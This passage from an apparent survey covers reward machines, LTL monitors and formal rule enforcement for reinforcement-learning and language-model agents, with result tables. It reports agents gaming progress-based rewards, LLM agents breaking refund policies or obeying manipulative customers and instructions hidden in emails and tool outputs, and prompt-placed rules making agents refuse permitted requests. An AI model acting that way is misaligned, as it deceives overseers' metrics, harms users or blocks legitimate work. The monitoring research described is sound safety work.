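On the grid, agents trained this way completed three of the four tasks in 94 to 100% of runs, and on the fourth they repeated a sequence of three visits about five times per run. The robot arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no run in the data involved deliberate handling of more than one box. It learned nothing on any of the robot tasks when the researchers removed the shaping or based it on the machine state alone. The researchers left γ out of the shaping term in these tests because agents learned better without it. Without γ, shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the optimal policy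 unchanged.

ARM-FM's intermediate rewards have a similar weakness. In one task, the reward machine gives the agent 0.2 for picking up a key, 0.3 for opening a door and 1 for reaching a goal, and it subtracts 0.2 if the agent loses the key. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that rewards like these don't change the optimal policy as long as no loop in the machine gives a net positive reward and the final reward exceeds the total an unfinished run can collect.

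The argument breaks down when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy always opens the door but never reaches the goal, which earns 0.5. Another completes the task in 15% of runs and achieves nothing in the rest. A complete run earns 2.5, including 1 from the environment, so the second policy averages 0.375 and loses to a policy that never finishes. (Discounting is left out here.)

On three hard grid tasks, ARM-FM's agent earned nearly the maximum reward, while three alternatives made no progress: the same learner without a machine, the same learner with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. An agent also learned to mine the diamond with the machine, but barely got started without it. The agents used for comparison had no intermediate rewards for the task's stages, so these results show how useful such rewards are, but not whether a generated machine is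 as good as a hand-written one.

ARM-FM also lets agents reuse what they learn. The language model writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key", and the policy receives a numerical encoding of this text instead of a label such as u₁. Similar instructions have similar encodings, so experience with a blue key can help with a red one. A single policy trained on ten tasks at once did well when it had both the machine's rewards and these encodings, but clearly worse when either was missing. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third that combined steps from the first two.

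### Results with labels from images

Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained their policies on fixed collections of recorded runs, using propositions and machines written by experts. They therefore tested generation and training separately, and the success rates below do not depend on the 114 correct machines. The comparison column shows the best of three methods that do not use a machine. One copies the recorded behaviour, and two use a vision-language model to judge the whole task.

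| World | Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Sequence | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| | Loop | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| | Logic | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| | Safety | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | Open | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| | Close+Lock | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| | Cube-in-Drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| | Cube+Window | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 3D room | Sequence | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| | Logic | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| | Safety | 0.18 | 0.56 |
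| | Alternation | 0.44 | 0.93 |

(The figures for Loop are completed rounds as a share of what an agent with correct labels achieves.)

RM-VLM did best on all 12 tasks, mostly by a wide margin. The recorded runs may have made the tasks easier than they would be elsewhere. In the grid and the 3D room, the program that collected the runs was usually following one of the test reward machines, so producing the data required correct labels.

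The effect of wrong labels is clearest in Close+Lock, where the robot has to close the drawer and the window and then lock both. Success was 0.16 when the system treated every label as correct, 0.53 when it kept a belief over machine states, and 0.97 with true labels. RM-VLM's belief also uses rules about the scene, such as that a locked drawer can't be opened. The version that treated every label as correct used a simpler machine without the extra states for these rules, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.53 reflects both the belief and the extra states.

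A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on Close+Lock with the same imperfect labels, so the labels alone don't explain the low score. But that algorithm did worse than the original on the two cube tasks, scoring 0.61 and 0.47 compared with 0.87 and 0.73. In the 3D room, using true labels hardly changed the scores. On the Safety task there, which forbids picking up any box, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58, so most of the failures must have come from the learning or the recorded data.

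Parac, Ardon and colleagues varied the label errors directly by flipping correct labels at random on the grid. When they flipped 2% of the labels, a system that treated its labels as correct entered the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of the Logic runs, and its success rate was 0.55. The success rate with the belief was 0.79.

### Why splitting the task helps

A reward machine could help a vision-language model by replacing one complicated question with several simple ones and by keeping track of what has already happened. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested these two benefits separately on the grid, using Generative Value Learning (GVL). In GVL, the model sees the images from a run in shuffled order and estimates how far the task has progressed in each. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's ranking of the images and their true order in 200 optimal runs, with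 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Task | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a red object or a triangle | One question about the whole task | 0.931 |
| | A separate question for each alternative | 0.944 |
| Reach a triangle, then a circle | One question about the whole task | 0.541 |
| | The same, with visited objects painted yellow | 0.878 |
| | The run divided where the agent reaches the triangle | 0.986 |

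Memory made a large difference, but simpler questions made almost none. An image of the agent on an empty square looks the same before and after it has visited the triangle, even though the task is further along after the visit. The coffee task has the same problem. Painting visited objects yellow adds the missing information to the image. A reward machine stores that information outside the image, so the objects don't need to be repainted.

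Memory is probably not the whole explanation. In the robot tasks, the image usually shows which parts are complete, such as whether the drawer is open, yet the methods without a machine still failed almost completely on three of the four tasks. The memory test covered only the grid, so it can't show what made the difference in the robot tasks.

### Models that judge the whole task

RM-VLM's comparison used general-purpose models as judges. ARM-FM also tested an older image model, CLIP, which rewarded the agent according to how well the current image matched a description of the finished task. With this reward, the agent made no progress on the grid tasks. *Large Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a vision-language model to judge robots. It produces three versions: one ranks images by progress, one estimates progress directly and one recognises completion. Such a judge might do better than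 the judges RM-VLM beat, but if it scores individual images, it would still need a memory for tasks whose progress the image doesn't show.

Learned reward models can also reward the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues trained a network on the same labelled runs that Ground-Compose-Reinforce used, to predict the reward for each complete task. On the robot tasks, the policy trained with this network earned high predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels. On most of the grid tasks, the network predicted almost no reward for anything, probably because the data contained few successful runs. Ground-Compose-Reinforce needed examples only of the individual propositions, not of complete tasks.

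### Reward code without a machine

A language model can also write an ordinary reward function. Text2Reward turns a description of a goal into Python code and uses human feedback to improve the code. Eureka automates the improvement by generating many reward functions and refining the better ones. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods struggle with long tasks because they treat each task as a whole.

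In their own system, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks and writes two functions, one that identifies the current subtask and one that scores progress. The agent receives a bonus for success plus ordinary reward shaping, with the progress score as the potential. On two simulated robot tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, success rates were close to 100%, compared with less than 15% for the other methods tested.

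Zhang and colleagues also tried using the agent's progress score directly as its reward at every step. The total reward then kept rising during training while the success rate fell, probably because the agent could collect reward by staying near the end of the task without finishing it. For example, waiting for 100 steps at a score of 0.9 gives a total reward of 90.

This system differs from a reward machine mainly in that it works out the subtask from the current state alone. That is enough if the state shows whether the gripper is holding the object, but the coffee task would need the missing fact added to the state. Reward code may be simpler for robot tasks in which all progress is visible. None of these papers trains agents both ways on the same tasks, so there is no direct evidence about which works better.

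### What short commands leave untested

A typical command in RM-VLM's tests is "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box." It names objects exactly as the scene description does, gives the order explicitly and omits nothing the agent needs to know. The prompts also include guidance on interpretation. The prompt for building machines says that a condition such as "never pick up X" should become a transition to the rejecting state, and one of the test commands says never to pick up a box. High accuracy in these tests is weak evidence of how well RM-VLM would handle vague requests such as "tidy up, but be careful with the vase".

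People also leave out conditions that seem obvious to them. Someone who asks for coffee probably won't mention the decorations, and a reward machine can match the request exactly without protecting them. ARM-FM's first machine didn't allow for a dropped key, a milder omission that a person noticed. A missing safety condition is harder to notice, especially if the agent never comes near the danger in training.

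Even a carefully worded command can be ambiguous. One grid task asks the agent to visit red objects before blue ones, but the command doesn't specify whether touching a blue object too early fails the task or simply doesn't count. In their translation test, Li and colleagues removed the ambiguity by stating that a visit out of order ends the run with no reward, a detail an ordinary user might not think to add.

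Finally, the sentence itself can be wrong. Li and colleagues list a Safety task in which the agent visits red, then blue, then green, but the description in their translation test puts green before blue. Both language models translated that description correctly in all five attempts, so an agent trained on the result would visit the objects in a different order from the original task.

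## Trials on robots and with language-model agents

A language model can control a robot or operate software without first learning a policy for the task. It reads the task in English and proposes the next action. Rules in the prompt influence its proposals, but nothing in the system checks whether it follows them. An automaton can check each action and allow, block or score it. Most of the systems below use LTL formulas and output a verdict instead of a reward.

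Most of the quantitative results come from controlled comparisons in simulators and software benchmarks. The evidence from physical robots is mainly small demonstrations. None of these studies reports on a system in everyday use.

### Instructions in text games

Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, tested whether learning agents use written instructions. In their cooking games, a program describes a kitchen in words and offers a list of commands. The opening text directs the agent to a cookbook, whose recipe might require chopping and frying a red potato. The agent earns points for collecting and preparing the ingredients, making the meal and eating it, but none for opening the cookbook.

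GATA, then the leading agent of its type, opened the cookbook in at most three of 20 test games. Training it on text without the instructions barely changed its scores, and forcing it to open the cookbook on its first move didn't improve them.

Tuli and colleagues then gave GATA its instructions as LTL formulas, which a hand-written translator produced from the game text. They update each formula by progression, as LTL2Action does, so each part drops out once the agent has completed it:

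| Event | Remaining formula |
|---|---|
| Agent reads the recipe | F has_potato ∧ F chopped ∧ F fried ∧ F meal_ready ∧ F eaten |
| Takes the potato | F chopped ∧ F fried ∧ F meal_ready ∧ F eaten |
| Chops and fries it | F meal_ready ∧ F eaten |
| Prepares the meal | F eaten |
| Eats the meal | true |

The agent reads the remaining formula as text. It receives an extra reward of 1 when a formula becomes true and −1 when one becomes false. A formula becoming false also ends the game. The recipe's formula can't become false, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The instruction to open the cookbook uses X ("next"), so it fails if the agent does anything else first. The propositions come from GATA's learned record of the game, not from the simulator.

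The LTL agent scored higher than GATA, most clearly on games that involve both cutting and cooking. An agent that earns three of four points in every game never finishes a meal, so points alone can mislead. On the games with both tasks, the LTL agent's success rate (the share of games it completed) was about 82% of the share of points it earned, compared with about 60% for GATA.

Without progression, an agent that saw the original formula throughout did worse than the agents without LTL. In games with several rooms, agents with and without LTL often failed to find the kitchen. The formula F at_kitchen specifies that the agent must eventually reach the kitchen, but not how to get there.

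### A monitor for a robot's next action

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor for robots that a language model controls. A person writes the constraints in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Software combines them into one automaton. GPT-4 then proposes one action at a time, and the monitor handles each proposal as follows:

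1. Predict which propositions the action would make true or false.
2. Advance the automaton accordingly.
3. Allow the action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state. If the agent proposes to stop, the automaton must already be in one.
4. Otherwise, block the action, add an explanation to the prompt and ask for another.

In one example, the agent in the kitchen has to go to the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. It first proposes the bathroom and gets an error message with the rule about the living room. It then proposes the living room and gets the rule about the bedroom. On its third attempt, it starts with the bedroom and completes the route.

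A language model writes these explanations, but the decision comes from the automaton, so a bad explanation can waste an attempt without letting a violation through. The monitor also enforces achievement conditions. In another run, the agent tried to stop after putting a book on a shelf, but the monitor blocked this because the rules required the agent to deliver some mail and visit the television afterwards.

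Yang and colleagues compared the monitor with an agent that had the constraints only in its prompt. They used 20 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with one to five constraints. The first set of constraints covered only the order of rooms, and the second also covered objects.

| Agent | Rooms: success | Rooms: safe | Objects: success | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
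| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The perfect safety rate follows from the design, because the simulator supplied correct propositions and an automaton also defined what counted as a violation. The success rate is more informative because it shows that blocking actions rarely stopped the agent from finishing. Without an expert (third row), mistranslated constraints let some violations through and kept the agent from completing some tasks.

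The researchers also tried two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten constraints, and ran each task twice. With the monitor, the agent succeeded in 98% of runs and was always safe. With the constraints only in the prompt, it also succeeded in 98% of runs, but only 34% of runs were safe, and none were safe with more than five constraints. The robot had access to the true states of objects and the researchers assumed no mechanical failures, so the trial tested planning under many rules but not perception. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) also uses LTL safety rules and a real robot, with attacks designed to make the language model misbehave.

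### Automata as controllers

An automaton can choose an agent's actions instead of checking those chosen by a language model. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022) describes a method that turns a language model's description of a task into an automaton that controls the agent. Before the agent acts, a program combines this controller with a model of the environment and checks whether every possible run satisfies an LTL formula. The result holds only if the model of the environment is correct.

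*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) adds a vision-language model that judges which propositions are true and how confident it is. In its robot-arm task, the arm must target a block, classify its colour, and only then place it or leave it. The work is a proof of concept and does not measure reliability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) uses checks on controllers as a training signal for the language model.

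A state machine can also organise an agent's work without specifying every action. In *MarkovSim* (2026), which covers engineering simulations, the agent generates a modelling step and moves to a verification state. If the check fails, the agent moves to a refinement state, revises the step and must return to verification. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) puts a state machine for a strategy game into the prompt for the language model to imitate. The machine's conditions, such as "when resources exceed threshold", are in English, so the model has to determine when they hold.

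### Rules for agents that use software

Software agents act by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. A monitor can read the tool's name and arguments directly, so it often needs no image classifier to determine which propositions are true.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer in a simulated shop who paid by credit card but insisted on a refund to PayPal. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With the researchers' system, Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

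Agent-C checks each proposed call against the history of calls and the shop's database. With open-weight models, it can do this while the model is still writing the call, and have the model rewrite only the faulty part. With closed models, it requests a new call. The table shows results on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

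| Model and tasks | Followed policy without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the policy in every run, as the design guarantees. Agent-C made a larger difference when simulated customers tried to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of 17 retail scenarios without Agent-C, and no model did so with it. The checks increased the average task time with the open model Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

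The guarantee covers the formula, which may be looser than the policy. Kamath and colleagues call their refund rule a faithful translation, but it checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". The policy requires an existing gift card, so the formula would accept one that doesn't exist, though the refund tool might catch the error.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compared four ways of enforcing rules in seven simulated services, including a bank and a library. The paper's system, ContrAgent, uses LTL for finite runs. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason and, where possible, the required next step, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. "Success" below is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

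| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted requests. In tasks with at least ten constraints, its success rate fell to 18%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 77% or above. With a weaker model, safety dropped to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but remained at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent was developed from software by Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

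A monitor can enforce only the rules it has. When Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded runs from 23 models, it caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute almost all the misses to rules missing from its library, not to wrong labels. A monitor also can't stop harm that involves no forbidden tool call. In recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other tool outputs, ContrAgent cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, and 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call.

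The same formulas can also score runs after they finish. In another customer-service benchmark, an agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. Claude 3.7 broke at least one rule in nearly all of the runs it passed, mostly the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks across the three domains with no violation in four attempts. Other violations looked more serious. In 46% of the telecom runs it passed, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

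### Household tasks

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to score household agents on both their plans and the results of carrying them out. Of GPT-5.5's plans, 86.9% were both successful and safe, compared with 51.7% of its executed runs. The execution test used a different simulator and different tasks, so execution may not explain the whole drop.

Claude Opus 4.7 also received feedback on its runs and could revise them up to three times. The feedback came either from the formal checker, which points out where a rule was broken, or from a second copy of the model acting as a judge. Task success improved by a similar amount with both, but safety improved about twice as much with the checker (10.8% compared with 5.2%). In nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, the judge either missed the problem or misidentified it. However, the checker had an advantage because its formulas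 also determined the final safety score.

Zhan and colleagues demonstrated two plans on a Franka robot arm for heating vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The first plan removed the can before heating, and the second didn't. The second broke the same rule on the real arm as in simulation. They note that this reflects the shared task description and doesn't test how well results transfer from simulation.

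A language model can also write the rules. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one model acts and another reviews its completed runs and proposes LTL constraints. One constraint in Minecraft, for example, forbids an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe from making another. On 100 household tasks, this raised completion by 25% over an existing planner. The system deletes a rule if the agent tries to break it too many times. This helps when the rule is wrong, but it also means that a safety rule offers little protection against an agent that keeps trying to break it.

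### Training language models on rule-following

A monitor leaves the language model unchanged, but training with a reward can teach the model to follow the rules. As future work, Xiao and colleagues suggest compiling their formulas into reward machines for training. *AgentLTL* (2026) already uses LTL compliance as part of the reward for agents that use tools. During training, average compliance on validation tasks rose from 0.51 to 0.77, and the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.73.

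*AgentLTL* rewards correct answers and similarity to a reference run as well as compliance, because an agent rewarded only for compliance could score well by doing almost nothing. All three measures rose together, so these figures don't show how much the LTL reward contributed.

*Tev* (2026) takes a related approach to long computer tasks, using a measure of progress as the potential for reward shaping. As with a reward machine's potentials, the agent gets feedback before it finishes, but the progress measure has to be reliable for tasks that can take hours. The researchers built 1,170 training environments in which a program can verify progress. On a set of computing and mathematics tasks, their model, TEV-27B, matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 when each had five attempts per task.
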